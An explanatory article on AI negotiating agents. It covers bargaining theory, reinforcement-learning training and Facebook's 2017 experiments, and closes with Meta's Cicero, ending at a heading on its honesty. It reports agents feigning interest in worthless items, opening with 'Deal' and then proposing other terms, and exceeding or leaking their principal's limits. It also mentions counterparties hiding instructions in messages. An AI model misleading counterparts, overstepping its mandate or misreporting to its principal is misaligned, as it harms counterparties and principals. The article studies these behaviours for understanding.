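# AI agents trained to negotiate: the tactics they learn and how well they represent people

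## Bargaining, reinforcement learning and acting for someone else

A negotiating agent is a computer program that bargains over a price or a contract for a person or organisation, called its principal. Early versions followed hand-written rules, while later ones learned from practice. *Let's Negotiate! A Survey of Negotiation Dialogue Systems* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) dates the first use of reinforcement learning in negotiation dialogue to 2005.

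In 2026, programs that spend their users' money became ordinary consumer products. Meta released a personal agent called Muse on 8 September, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Muse Rival Arrives Half-Baked* (2026), and OpenAI followed the same month with one called Dots. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI opened Dots in December to anyone paying $20 a month. With access to the right accounts, Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases. Buying at a marked price takes no bargaining, but some companies already use software to bargain for them. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use it to negotiate binding contracts with suppliers, in volumes that no human team could manage, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026).

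In such a case, the principal typically sees a price and perhaps a summary. The agent chose the words that led to that price, and if it learned them by being trained to maximize a score, perhaps nobody decided in advance what it would say.

### A bag of rice

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) gives a simple example in which a buyer can get a bag of rice on the open market for $2.00 and a seller can sell the same bag there for $1.00. These are their outside options, meaning what each gets if they don't reach a deal. Here the outside options determine the reservation prices, the worst price each would accept, because the buyer has no reason to pay this seller more than $2.00 and the seller has no reason to take less than $1.00.

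The surplus is the gap between the two reservation prices, $1.00. Any price in between leaves both sides better off, and the price only determines how they split the surplus. At $1.30, the buyer saves 70 cents and the seller gains 30, so the buyer gets 70 per cent of the surplus. If they fail to agree, they lose the whole dollar.

When the buyer's maximum price is below the seller's minimum, there is no surplus and the right outcome is no deal. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) deliberately set up about a third of their test negotiations this way. The deal rate, the share of negotiations that end in agreement, therefore means little by itself, because an agent that always makes a deal will sometimes make one at a loss.

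Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed a way to pick a price by setting conditions that a bargain between two rational people should meet. No other available bargain should be better for both of them. If their positions are symmetrical, they should gain equally. The outcome should not change if options they would not have chosen are removed, or if either person's satisfaction is measured in different units. The only rule that meets all of these conditions is to choose the bargain that maximises the product of the two people's gains, with each gain measured from what that person would have without a deal.

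For the rice, with a price *p*, the product is

(2.00 − *p*) × (*p* − 1.00).

The product of the two sides' gains is 0.16 at $1.80 and 0.21 at $1.30, and it reaches its maximum of 0.25 at $1.50. In general, with a buyer's limit *b* and a seller's limit *s*, the maximum is at *p* = (*b* + *s*) / 2. The Nash bargaining solution therefore splits the gains evenly when both sides count them in money.

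The even split depends on the outside options. If the buyer finds another shop selling the rice for $1.60, the surplus shrinks to 60 cents and the even split drops by 20 cents to $1.30, even though the buyer hasn't haggled any better.

### What hidden limits do to a bargain

Nash assumed that each bargainer "has full knowledge of the tastes and preferences of the other". If the limits are private instead, a buyer who has found no cheaper shop can claim to have found one. If the seller believes this and offers to split the difference, the price is $1.30, the same as if the shop existed, and the buyer saves 20 cents by lying. The seller also has a reason to lie, since pretending that the minimum is $1.40 would move the even split to $1.70.

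If both make these claims at once, the midpoint of $1.40 and $1.60 is $1.50, the same as if both had been honest. But if each exaggerates a little more, so that the buyer claims a maximum of $1.40 and the seller a minimum of $1.50, no price seems to suit both, and they miss a deal worth a dollar.

One might hope to cure this with better rules. A neutral broker could take sealed reports from both sides, say, and set the price so that neither side gains by shading the truth. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no set of rules can do everything one would want here. Their theorem concerns one buyer, one seller and one indivisible object. Each side knows what the object is worth to itself and treats the other's value as a random draw from a known range, independent of its own. Every value in a range is possible, the two ranges overlap,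 and both sides care only about their average gain in money. Then, without a subsidy from outside, no mechanism can at once

- leave both sides willing to take part, whatever their own value turns out to be,
- make honest reporting the best policy for each side when the other is honest, and
- bring about the sale whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

The result applies to every kind of bargaining, with or without a broker, because of an argument that economists call the revelation principle. In any bargaining game, a broker could ask both sides for their true values and then play the strategies they would have settled on themselves. Neither side would have a reason to lie to this broker, because anyone who did would also have had a reason to change strategy in the original game. So to prove the result for all bargaining, it is enough to prove it for cases where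 neither side has a reason to lie to the broker.

Myerson and Satterthwaite work through an example in which a buyer and a seller each value an object at somewhere between $0 and $1, with all values equally likely. Both name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is higher, the object sells at the midpoint. In the equilibrium they examine, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy, the seller asks for two thirds of its value plus 25 cents, and the buyer offers two thirds of its value plus about 8 cents. A seller who values the object at 40 cents therefore asks for about 52 cents, and a buyer who values it at 60 cents offers about 48, so they don't trade, even though a sale would have gained them 20 cents in total. Trade happens only when the buyer values the object at least 25 cents more than the seller does.

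That loses about 44 per cent of the worthwhile deals, but they are the small ones, so the pair still collects about 84 per cent of the gains from perfect trading. No other voluntary bargaining rules do better in this case. For the lost deals to go through, an outsider would have to put in nearly 17 cents per meeting, which is as much as the pair would gain on average from perfect trading.

The theorem applies only when the two sides' ranges overlap, which matters for reading the experiments. In their rice negotiations, Miceli-Barone and colleagues draw the seller's minimum from between $1.20 and $2.10, and the buyer's maximum from between $2.10 and $3.00. These ranges meet but do not overlap, so with a fixed price of $2.10 every pair could make a deal and nobody would have a reason to lie. If two agents fail to agree in a test like that, the theorem does not explain the failure. In the negotiations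 that Bergemann and colleagues set up, the ranges do overlap, and even ideal bargainers should miss some deals.

The theorem's reach is also disputed. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, trace the impossibility to the assumption that a dollar is worth the same to a trader whatever happens. They find that efficient trade becomes possible again if traders are sufficiently averse to risk, or if their wealth has a large enough effect on what they will pay. This exception probably applies more to people than to software, because an agent whose score rises cent for cent with the money it saves is close to the risk-neutral trader of the 1983 model.

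### Several issues at once

When two sides negotiate only over price, every cent the buyer saves is a cent the seller loses. Most contracts also cover terms such as delivery dates, quantities and warranties, so both sides can gain by giving way on different terms. Nash's example is a trade without money. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. The pen is worth 10 to Bill and 1 to Jack, while the book is worth 2 to Bill and 4 to Jack. The product of their gains is largest when Bill gives Jack everything except the box and Jack gives Bill everything except the hat. Bill then gains 12 points and Jack gains 5.

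Researchers call bargaining over one price distributive, and bargaining with room for such exchanges integrative. Zhan and colleagues sort the field's datasets by this distinction. Integrative bargaining gives people a reason to talk openly, since Bill and Jack cannot find the good swap unless each has some idea of what the other likes. It also gives them new ways to mislead each other. For example, Jack hardly cares about the pen, but he could pretend to treasure it and demand something extra for giving it up.

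### How a program learns to bargain

Reinforcement learning trains a program by having it practice a task and scoring the results. The program's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next message or offer, given the conversation so far and its private instructions. In recent work, the policy is a large language model. Training tries to raise the score, called the reward, which in negotiation is usually given only at the end, when the price is known.

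Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, train a buyer with a reward that fits on one line:

reward = (budget − final price) / |budget − seller's cost|

A buyer with a budget of $2.00 who gets the rice for $1.30 scores 0.7. Paying the full $2.00 or walking away scores 0. An offer above the budget ends the negotiation at once with a score of −1. The score does not depend on how the buyer talked the price down.

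Most recent studies of trained negotiators use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model plays out several negotiations from the same starting point (eight, for Bergemann and colleagues), and the algorithm scores each one by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. The algorithm then adjusts the model to make the choices in the better runs slightly more likely and those in the worse runs slightly less likely.

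Suppose that a model tries to buy the rice four times. It pays $1.80, $1.50 and $1.30 in three of the runs and gets no deal in the fourth. The rewards are 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0, which average 0.35. Training then pushes the model towards what it did in the runs that ended at $1.50 and $1.30. It pushes the model away from what it did in the run that ended at $1.80, although that deal was better than no deal.

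In the version Bergemann and colleagues describe, every word in a run gets the same score. If the model got to $1.30 by inventing a rival shop, it becomes more likely to repeat the invention next time, along with the greeting and the opening offer. Over many runs, training should favor the habits that helped over those that were merely present, but the algorithm can't distinguish honest habits that helped from dishonest ones.

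The learner also needs an opponent in these practice negotiations, and one option is a model that stays fixed while the learner changes. Bergemann and colleagues train against OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They say a fixed opponent makes it easier to work out which choices led to good results, and prevents the two models from drifting into odd arrangements that work only between them. Liu and colleagues also check their fixed seller's behavior. If the seller breaks its own cost limit, the software intercepts the turn so that the buyer cannot learn to exploit the seller's mistakes.

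Training against one opponent pulls the policy towards the best response to that opponent, including its quirks. That response may not work on anyone else, and a counterparty who has worked out the agent's habits may be able to exploit them.

In self-play, the agent negotiates against copies of itself, so its opponent improves as it does. This also brings back the risk that the two sides will drift together. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained the same small model, Qwen3-8B, either as buyer or seller against an unchanging partner, or in both roles at once.

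### Lying, misleading and withholding

People in this field use "deception" loosely for different kinds of behavior, and the differences matter a good deal when an agent represents someone. For example, a seller might be willing to accept $1.00 for the rice.

Lying is stating a falsehood. The seller tells the buyer that the wholesaler charges $1.60.

Misleading someone means creating a false belief with true or vague words. Miceli-Barone and colleagues describe an exchange in which a seller agent, run on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, offered goods at $1.95 as a "fair price" when it would have accepted $1.29. "Fair" is too vague to be false, but a buyer could easily take it to mean that the seller would not go much lower.

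Withholding means not revealing what one knows. For example, a buyer asks for the seller's lowest price, and the seller offers $1.70 without answering the question.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues turn these distinctions into a scale from 0 to 4, on which a language model that can see both sides' true limits grades each conversation. Outright lies score 0, misleading statements 1 and withholding 2. An agent scores 3 if it is open while still pursuing its own interest, and 4 if it helps the other side even to its own disadvantage. The two models used as judges, GPT-5.2 and GLM 5.2, differed on which statements were lies and which were only misleading, but they ranked the experiments by honesty in almost the same order. The researchers add that words like "lying" are metaphors when applied to a program. That seems right, but it does little to weaken the measurement, since one can compare a statement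 about a price limit with the actual limit without settling what the program intended.

A high score on this scale does not make an agent a good negotiator. An agent that scores 4 would tell the seller that its principal can pay $2.00, and the principal would be right to object. Withholding a reservation price is ordinary bargaining, and most of the argument is about behavior that scores lower than that.

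### What a principal needs from a representative

An agent has to pursue what its principal wants, and price is often only part of that. A café owner who buys rice every week may prefer to pay ten cents more and keep a supplier who will still answer the phone next month. An agent rewarded only for price has no reason to protect anything else. The problem grows when the negotiation covers several issues, because an agent that does not know how much Bill likes the pen cannot make the right trade for him, however well it bargains.

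The agent has to stay within its mandate, the instructions and limits under which it may commit its principal, including the reservation price. Liu and colleagues found that existing language models, acting as buyers without special training, often gave in within the first few turns. Some told the seller their private limit, and some went over their own budget to force a purchase through.

Keeping a limit is harder when the counterparty is trying to break it, so resistance to manipulation deserves separate attention. Bergemann and colleagues had five models negotiate with one another under instructions that forbade loss-making deals. When no acceptable price existed, GPT-4.1 as seller sold below its own minimum 2.3 per cent of the time on average, and 11.5 per cent of the time when the buyer was OpenAI's o3. When o3 bargained against itself, neither side broke its limit. These models date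 from 2025 and newer ones may keep to their limits better, but the variation between opponents suggests that testing against mild ones can badly understate the risk. Besides using persuasion, a counterparty can hide instructions in a message, hoping the agent will follow them as if they came from its own principal.

Last, the principal needs an honest account afterwards, including what the agent told the other side in the principal's name. The law already places duties of this kind on people who negotiate for others. The need is, if anything, greater with software, because the result alone doesn't show how well the agent negotiated. A price of $1.70 for the rice is very good if the seller's minimum was $1.65 and poor if it was $1.00. If the agent reports that the seller would go no lower, its principal usually cannot check. The system built by Bergemann and colleagues helps by recording every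 binding offer separately from the chat, so anyone can see what the agent offered and when, though not whether what it said between offers was true. Researchers can grade their agents because they set both sides' limits themselves. The reward formula of Liu and colleagues, for example, includes the seller's cost, which the buyer's principal will normally never see.

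## Facebook's 2017 agents that bargained over books, hats and balls

Much of the later work on trained negotiators starts from an experiment at Facebook's AI laboratory. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) built a program that bargained in ordinary English. It learned every part of the task from examples and practice: reading the other side's messages, deciding what to ask for and wording the reply. Earlier programs of this kind translated each message into a formal code and picked their next move in that code. Facebook's announcement that June described the work as a step towards "a personalized digital assistant", so the idea of an agent acting for somebody was present from the start.

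### The game and the people who played it

Two players see the same pool of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private point values for the items, which add up to 10 for the whole pool. The players always want some of the same things, so they cannot both score 10. They chat until one of them declares a deal, and then each separately enters the division they think they agreed on. Both score zero if the entries differ or if they give up, which they can do after ten turns.

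Each player's outside option is therefore zero. The players usually value the items differently, so a good swap is often possible, as it was for Nash's Bill and Jack.

Lewis and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to play the game with each other. They collected 5,808 dialogues covering 2,236 combinations of items and values. Workers earned 15 cents a dialogue, plus 5 cents for a maximum score. The dialogues averaged 6.6 turns and fewer than eight words a turn. About 80 per cent ended in a deal, and the average score was 6.0.

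### Imitation, practice and looking ahead

In the first stage, a neural network learned to imitate dialogues by predicting the next word from the words so far and one player's point values. It learned to predict both players' words, so it could also continue a conversation by playing both parts. Another part of the system read the finished dialogue and worked out who would get which items.

The resulting agent wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. One likely reason, according to Lewis and colleagues, is that there are only a few ways to say yes and many ways to make a counter-offer. Any single counter-offer is therefore less probable than "deal", so a program that writes whatever is probable tends to accept.

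The second stage was reinforcement learning. The researchers took two copies of the imitation model, froze one and let the other practice against it. After each game, every word the learner had written received a credit:

credit for the word at position *t* = 0.95^(*T* − *t*) × (*r* − *μ*)

Here *r* is the learner's score in that game, *μ* is the running average of its scores so far, and *T* is the length of the dialogue. Training then changed the network's parameters *θ* in the direction

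Σ credit × ∇ log *p*(word | earlier words, own point values),

summed over the learner's words, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the word and ∇ is the direction in which changing *θ* raises log *p* fastest. In other words, the update makes a word with positive credit more likely in that situation and a word with negative credit less likely.

If the average score so far is 6 and the learner scores 9, the last word of the dialogue gets a credit of 3, and a word ten places earlier gets about 1.8. If the other side walks away, the learner scores 0 and the last word gets −6. This method is an older and simpler relative of GRPO. It compares each score with an average over many different games, so a learner that draws easy values gets credit for its luck.

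After every four updates of this kind, the researchers made one update on the human dialogues to keep the learner's English from getting worse. The learner played 4,086 practice games in all.

The third technique, called rollouts, involves no further training. Before each message, the agent drafts 10 candidates. For each one, it simulates the rest of the conversation five times, writing both sides' lines, and counts the points it ends up with. It gives less weight to endings where the two sides might record different deals. Then it sends the candidate with the best average. The researchers tried rollouts on both the plain imitation model and the one trained further with reinforcement learning.

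### Asking for worthless books

One transcript from this work has become the standard example of a machine that learned to bluff. The agent, which used both reinforcement learning and rollouts, was bargaining with a person over these items:

| | Value to the agent | Value to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 4 books | 0 each | 1 each |
| 2 hats | 5 each | 2 each |
| 1 ball | 0 | 2 |

The agent opened with "You can have the ball if I can have everything else." The person refused, complaining that the ball was "not going to give me anything". The agent then said it needed the hats and the person could have the rest, and the person agreed. The agent scored 10 out of 10 and the person scored 6.

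The opening offer would have left the person with 2 points, so the second offer looked like a generous concession. The agent lost no points by giving up the four books, because they were worth nothing to it. Lewis and colleagues report "numerous cases" of this feigned interest and conclude that their agents "learnt to deceive" without anyone designing them to.

A reward for points alone could favor such a move. Suppose, using invented percentages, that when the agent asks outright for both hats, people accept 60 per cent of the time and otherwise hold out for one hat each. The agent then averages 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 points. If asking for the books first makes people grateful enough to accept 80 per cent of the time, the average rises to 9. The agent loses no points by demanding the books or by dropping them, and the reward contains no term for what the person comes to believe.

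But the transcript can't show that this is what happened, let alone that the agent meant to deceive. People often open a negotiation by asking for nearly everything, and a program trained only to imitate them might do the same. The agent also chose each message from a few randomly generated drafts, using five simulations to score each one, so any one choice depended a good deal on chance. Lewis and colleagues don't count the cases or compare them with how often the imitation model asked for things it didn't need. If the trained agent did so more often, especially when the other side wanted those things, the evidence for a learned tactic would be much stronger.

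Lewis and colleagues remark that deceiving someone requires guessing what they believe. Their agent had no separate representation of anyone's beliefs. It simulated what the other side might write next, without knowing that side's values.

The agent was slightly more honest than its reputation suggests, because it may have misled the person but didn't lie. It made an offer and never said that the books were worth anything to it. The nearest thing to a false statement came from the person, for whom the ball was in fact worth 2 points. The final division is also the one that Nash's rule would pick, since it gives the higher product of the two scores. That product is 10 × 6 = 60, compared with 5 × 8 = 40 if each side had taken one hat and the person had taken everything else. The person therefore got a reasonable deal, but may have misunderstood how it came about.

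The agent with both methods also had a less famous but seemingly more troublesome habit. It sometimes began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then proposed something different. In the human dialogues, messages that start this way tend to come at the end, and the other player rarely keeps bargaining. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the agent learned this pattern and used it to get counter-offers accepted, which would not require a theory of mind. The agent's human partners found the habit frustrating. In a follow-up, *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, Yarats and Lewis (2017) saw it only in agents that used rollouts, and noted that it worked well against their own models. A principal might find it hard to defend a contract reached this way.

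### Beating the other side and serving one's own

Lewis and colleagues tested four agents on combinations of items and values not used in training, first against the imitation model and then against people. They told the human players that their opponents were also human, and few seemed to realise otherwise. Each pair of scores below gives the agent's average first and counts failed negotiations as zero.

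| Agent | Against the imitation model | Against people | Games with people that ended in a deal | Agent's score per deal with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% | 6.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% | 6.4 |
| Rollouts | 7.3 to 5.1 | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% | 7.1 |
| Both | 8.3 to 4.2 | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% | 8.0 |

Reinforcement learning raised the agent's score against the imitation model from 5.4 to 7.1, but lowered its score against people from 4.7 to 4.3. With people, the agent trained this way did slightly better in the deals it made, but it made fewer of them.

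The agent with both methods was the only one that outscored its human partners, and by that measure Facebook was right to announce that its best agent matched human negotiators. But someone choosing an agent to negotiate for them would do better with the imitation model with rollouts. It earned 5.2 points per negotiation, slightly less than its human partners, while the agent that beat people earned 4.6. That agent earned 8.0 points per deal but closed only 57 per cent of its negotiations, and it would have needed to close 65 per cent to earn 5.2.

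Beating the other side and serving the person the agent represents are different goals. An agent can widen its lead by lowering the other side's score, but this doesn't get the person any more of the items they want. A test that reports only who won therefore doesn't measure how well the agent served that person.

The agents trained or steered to score points often rephrased the same demand turn after turn. The imitation model eventually accepted, but people often walked away with zero points rather than give in. If the workers in these tests were paid on terms like those of the workers who supplied the dialogues, refusing cost them a few cents at most. Someone who really needed the goods might put up with more.

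Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, later traced the stubbornness to the frozen partner. Since four fifths of the human dialogues end in agreement, a model that imitates them will agree to almost anything. In one of their examples, the partner accepts a deal that leaves it with 0 points out of 10. A learner that practices on such a partner rarely sees a negotiation fail, so it doesn't learn that compromise helps. When the researchers had two such learners negotiate with each other, both kept repeating what they wanted.

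The researchers then kept the selfish reward but trained a new agent against one of these uncompromising agents, and gave both sides zero if they had no deal after 20 messages. In about 100 conversations per agent, people failed to reach a deal with the original kind of agent 19.8 per cent of the time, and with the new one 9.7 per cent. People also scored more against the new agent, averaging 6.2 points rather than 4.7. The new agent itself averaged 5.9 points and the original 5.6, which is too small a difference to mean much in a sample of this size. The results suggest that much of the trouble in 2017 came from the partner the agent trained against, and that an agent rewarded only for its own score can still learn to leave something for the other side.

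### The language that wasn't secret

Lewis and colleagues froze the practice partner because the pair drifted away from English when both copies learned. The game's score doesn't depend on grammar, so two programs that change together can use any words that lead to a high-scoring division, and each update can carry them further from the way people write. One message from these experiments began "Balls have zero to me to me to me" and continued that way. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, explained that repetition could work as a code, so that saying "the" five times might mean wanting five of something.

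Even with a frozen partner and regular practice on human dialogues, the agent drifted somewhat from the way people negotiate. Reinforcement learning raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts human text, from 5.47 to 5.86. Part of the increase may reflect strategy rather than bad English, since an agent that refuses more offers than people do will also predict their words less well.

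Facebook's researchers stopped the runs in which the bots drifted away from English because they wanted bots that could talk to people, and they changed the training to reward proper English. In the summer of 2017, news stories claimed that the company had shut down its chatbots in alarm because they had invented a private language. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) collected some of the headlines, including one from an Australian broadcaster about an "artificial intelligence emergency", and pointed out that there was no emergency. Mike Lewis told the fact-checking site Snopes that "there was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." Batra called the coverage "clickbaity", according to Business Standard's *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible* (2017), and noted that research on agents that invent languages goes back decades.

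An experiment at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes the sinister reading even less plausible. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) had pairs of agents divide up peppers, cherries and strawberries while exchanging strings of symbols that had no meaning at the start. When each agent earned only its own points, the symbols stayed useless, and the pairs collected 75 per cent of the points jointly available, compared with 77 per cent when they could not communicate. When both agents earned the sum of the two scores, they learned to use the symbols and collected 99 per cent. Selfish bargainers have little reason to believe each other's unverifiable messages, so they have little reason to develop a language. Cao and colleagues suspect that this would change if the same agents met repeatedly and could punish each other for lying.

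The drift does matter, because a principal who wants to check what the agent promised needs a record that a person can read.

### Separating the strategy from the wording

In the 2017 design, the same parameters controlled what the agent asked for and how it phrased the request, so any update that improved the bargaining could also damage the English. Yarats and Lewis had the agent first choose one of 50 codes, each representing a type of message with a particular effect on the conversation, and then turn the code into words. Reinforcement learning adjusted only the choice of code. Agents trained the older way repeated the same message in 12 per cent of dialogues, compared with 1 per cent for the new agents.

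In these tests, reinforcement learning also helped against people, raising the score of the older word-by-word design from 5.30 to 6.01. A few months earlier, it had lowered the score. Yarats and Lewis report no deal rates for these games, so it is hard to tell whether people had become more patient with the agents or found them less annoying. Rollouts still did better than reinforcement learning, scoring 6.99, and the new design with rollouts scored 7.45.

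He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, made the separation explicit. In their system, a parser uses simple rules to turn each incoming message into a short label, which they call a coarse dialogue act. For example, "I am willing to pay $15" becomes propose(price=15). A manager, which is a trained network, reads the sequence of labels and picks the next one. A generator then finds a suitable sentence that a person wrote in a similar situation and fills in the price. Reinforcement learning changes only the manager, so it cannot spoil the grammar.

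CraigslistBargain, a dataset of 6,682 dialogues, was meant to be closer to real haggling than dividing hats and balls. Hired workers played buyer and seller, using 1,402 advertisements for cars, bikes, furniture, phones and other goods from the classified-ads site Craigslist. Both saw the asking price, and the buyer had a private target of 50, 70 or 90 per cent of it. The dialogues have about twice as many words per turn as Facebook's. In one, the seller of a ten-year-old television asks $275, the buyer's target is $192, and they settle on $225 with delivery. People praised their goods, threw in extras and appealed to sympathy, with one buyer mentioning a very sick mother. Since the workers were playing assigned roles, such details were presumably made up, and a program that learns from these dialogues also learns from the bluffing.

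The researchers trained managers with three different rewards, and each reward produced different tactics. A manager rewarded for long conversations asked more questions and delayed making an offer. When selling, a manager rewarded for fairness tended to let the buyer name a price first, because it needed to know the buyer's target to aim for a price in the middle. The manager rewarded for its own profit named its price and did not change it.

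That last agent got everything it wanted in the deals it made with people on CraigslistBargain, but it reached a deal only 22 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for pairs of people. On Facebook's game it averaged 3.3 points and reached a deal 38 per cent of the time. A version that learned its moves from people and followed hand-written rules for concessions, without reinforcement learning, averaged 5.2 points and reached a deal 72 per cent of the time. Separating strategy from wording fixed the garbled English but not the stubbornness. The stubbornness, according to He and colleagues, came from training with a practice partner that tended to agree after a few rounds of insistence, whereas people got annoyed.

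Three years later, Kwon, Karamcheti and colleagues (2021) found the same problem in *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents*. Even when they used dialogue acts on the Facebook game, agents trained against a fixed partner kept making it the same unfair proposal. To remedy this, the researchers let the partner learn too. Whenever an agent made a move its partner had not predicted, an "expert" showed the partner how to respond, and the partner trained on the answer. The improved partner could then reject the repeated unfair proposals and accept good swaps. The expert in these experiments was another model, though ideally it would be a person.

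### Selfish and prosocial bargainers

Researchers can also change what the agent tries to maximise instead of changing its partner. Sunder, Vig and colleagues (2018) did this for contracts in *Prosocial or Selfish?*. Two agents had to agree on which of six clauses to include. Each clause gained or lost each side a number of points that only that side knew. The agents exchanged rows of six zeros and ones instead of sentences, so both could learn at once without any risk of their English deteriorating. They had to agree within 30 offers.

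A selfish agent's reward was its own points. A prosocial agent received its own points only if both sides gained from the deal and neither could have scored more without the other scoring less. Otherwise it received a penalty. Both kinds of agent received that same penalty if the talks failed.

Two selfish agents that had not trained together reached a deal 59 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for two prosocial ones. The researchers then had 38 colleagues play against all of the agents. The most successful selfish agent averaged 0.61 of the maximum score, and its human opponents averaged 0.39. A prosocial agent that had trained with another prosocial one averaged 0.58, and its opponents 0.62. Selfishness therefore raised the agent's own score by 0.03 and lowered its opponents' by 0.23. The selfish agent also failed to reach a deal 28 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per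 cent for the prosocial one. The colleagues earned a reward for each game in which they outscored the agent, so they may have been harder to settle with than people who only wanted a good deal.

A prosocial reward isn't automatically better for the person an agent represents. In the experiment by Cao and colleagues, the prosocial agents maximised the sum of both scores. Such an agent will give up anything the other side values slightly more, which few people would want from a representative. Chawla and colleagues rewarded their fair agents with their own score minus three quarters of the gap between the two scores, whichever side was ahead. Under this rule, winning 10 to 6 counts as 7, which is less than the 8 an agent gets from an 8 to 8 split. People liked these agents better and walked away only 5 or 6 per cent of the time, and the agents' own scores did not differ significantly from those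 of the selfish ones.

In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) trained OpenAI's large language model GPT-3.5 to bargain over the same books, hats and balls, using different rewards. The reward was the agent's own score plus its partner's score multiplied by a number from −1 to 1. At −1, the reward was the agent's lead over its partner. Agents trained this way learned to make deals with copies of themselves, but in early trials they routinely failed to agree with people. At 0, where only the agent's own score counted, training raised the deal rate with people from 13.3 to 76.5 per cent and the average score from 0.8 to 4.9.

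### What later systems kept

The fear that agents trained this way will stop using normal English has mostly faded. Liao and colleagues let GPT-3.5 play 500 games against itself, trained it on the conversations with above-average scores, and repeated this up to ten times. The messages stayed readable even though both players changed together, which had ruined the language in 2017. When the model was rewarded only for its own score, the conversations became shorter and less varied. When it was rewarded for the two players' combined score, they grew longer and kept their range of words. A model trained on so much human text may be less likely to drift from it, or ten rounds may be too few to cause drift. False or inconsistent messages also became rarer, though later experiments on dishonesty complicate that result. The gains with people came almost entirely from closing more deals rather than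 bargaining better within them. Researchers who still worry about drift often add a penalty for straying from human-like text, which serves the same purpose as Facebook's regular training on human dialogues.

Now that fluent language models are available, fewer designs need a separate component to word the agent's messages. Some still separate offers from talk. In *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chang (2020) trained networks on numerical offers alone, without any dialogue. Bergemann and colleagues keep both, but record binding offers separately.

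Liu and colleagues also kept the frozen partner, as did Bergemann and colleagues. Their partners are language models far more capable than the 2017 imitation model and may not give in to simple repetition.

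## Diplomacy: agents that make promises to people and to each other

In Facebook's game, a deal took effect as soon as both players entered the same division of the items. Many agreements outside the laboratory are promises to do something later, so the other side has to trust the person making the promise. Researchers study such promises in Diplomacy, a board game first sold in 1959.

In Diplomacy, seven players each command a European power on the eve of the First World War. A player wins by controlling 18 of the map's 34 supply centres. Each turn begins with private conversations, mostly between pairs of players. Everyone then writes orders for their armies and fleets, which all take effect at once, with no dice involved. A unit can support another player's attack, and without such help it is hard to get past an equal opponent. Players therefore need allies, although usually only one of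 them can win and the rules don't require anyone to keep a promise.

### How Cicero planned its moves and chose its words

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe Cicero, a program that Meta built to play the game in ordinary English. The team included Mike Lewis, who had led the 2017 work. Cicero's language model had 2.7 billion parameters, which is very small by today's standards.

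Practice against copies of itself would not have been enough. An earlier program that learned this way was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy but did badly among several people, because it ignored the conventions that human allies expect. The team therefore penalised departures from human play. Cicero's planner treats each player as trying to maximise

expected result − *λ* × *D*(*π*, *τ*).

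Here *π* is the player's policy and *τ* is the policy of a network that imitates people, taking the conversation so far into account. *D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far *π* strays from *τ*, and *λ* sets the cost of straying. The best policy under this rule gives each possible order a probability proportional to

*τ*(order) × exp(expected result of the order / *λ*).

Suppose that people in a given position attack a neighbour 10 per cent of the time, and that attacking would raise the expected result from 0.25 to 0.30. The planner's predicted probability of an attack is 23 per cent when *λ* is 0.05 and 94 per cent when *λ* is 0.01. When *λ* is very large, it stays close to 10 per cent. The team used the same kind of penalty during self-play, when Cicero was learning the value of different positions.

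Cicero based every message on an "intent", a list of planned moves for itself and for the person it was writing to. To train the language model to connect messages with intents, the researchers had to label millions of human messages with matching moves. The moves players made would have been poor labels, since some players were lying. So the researchers trained another model to predict moves from conversations, using only turns in which an automatic lie detector found no deception, and used that model's predictions as the labels.

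During a game, Cicero's half of the intent was what it planned to do that turn. For the other person's half, it chose the move that helped Cicero most from those the person seemed likely to make.

Filters then checked each draft. Sixteen classifiers looked for nonsense, and a separate check removed messages that didn't fit the intent. Another filter removed messages that would hurt Cicero's prospects, for example by telling a player about a coming attack, so Cicero withheld information by design.

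Cicero's messages usually matched its plans. Expert players judged that 93 per cent of unfiltered drafts fitted the plan, compared with 83 per cent when the model wrote without an intent. In a separate test, the intent filter caught 65 per cent of the mismatches and discarded 24 per cent of all messages. If these figures held in real games, about 3 per cent of the messages Cicero sent would have accidentally contradicted its plan.

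### Forty games against people

Between August and October 2022, the team entered Cicero in 40 games of an online league. The website told users that it took part in AI research, but the 82 opponents didn't know they were facing a program in these games. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and Cicero sent 5,277 messages in all.

Cicero's average score was 25.8 per cent, while its opponents averaged 12.4. Seven equally good players would average about 14 per cent each. Cicero ranked in the top tenth of players who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. No message during the games suggested that anyone had recognised it as a program, though one player voiced a suspicion afterwards.

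### The dispute over its honesty

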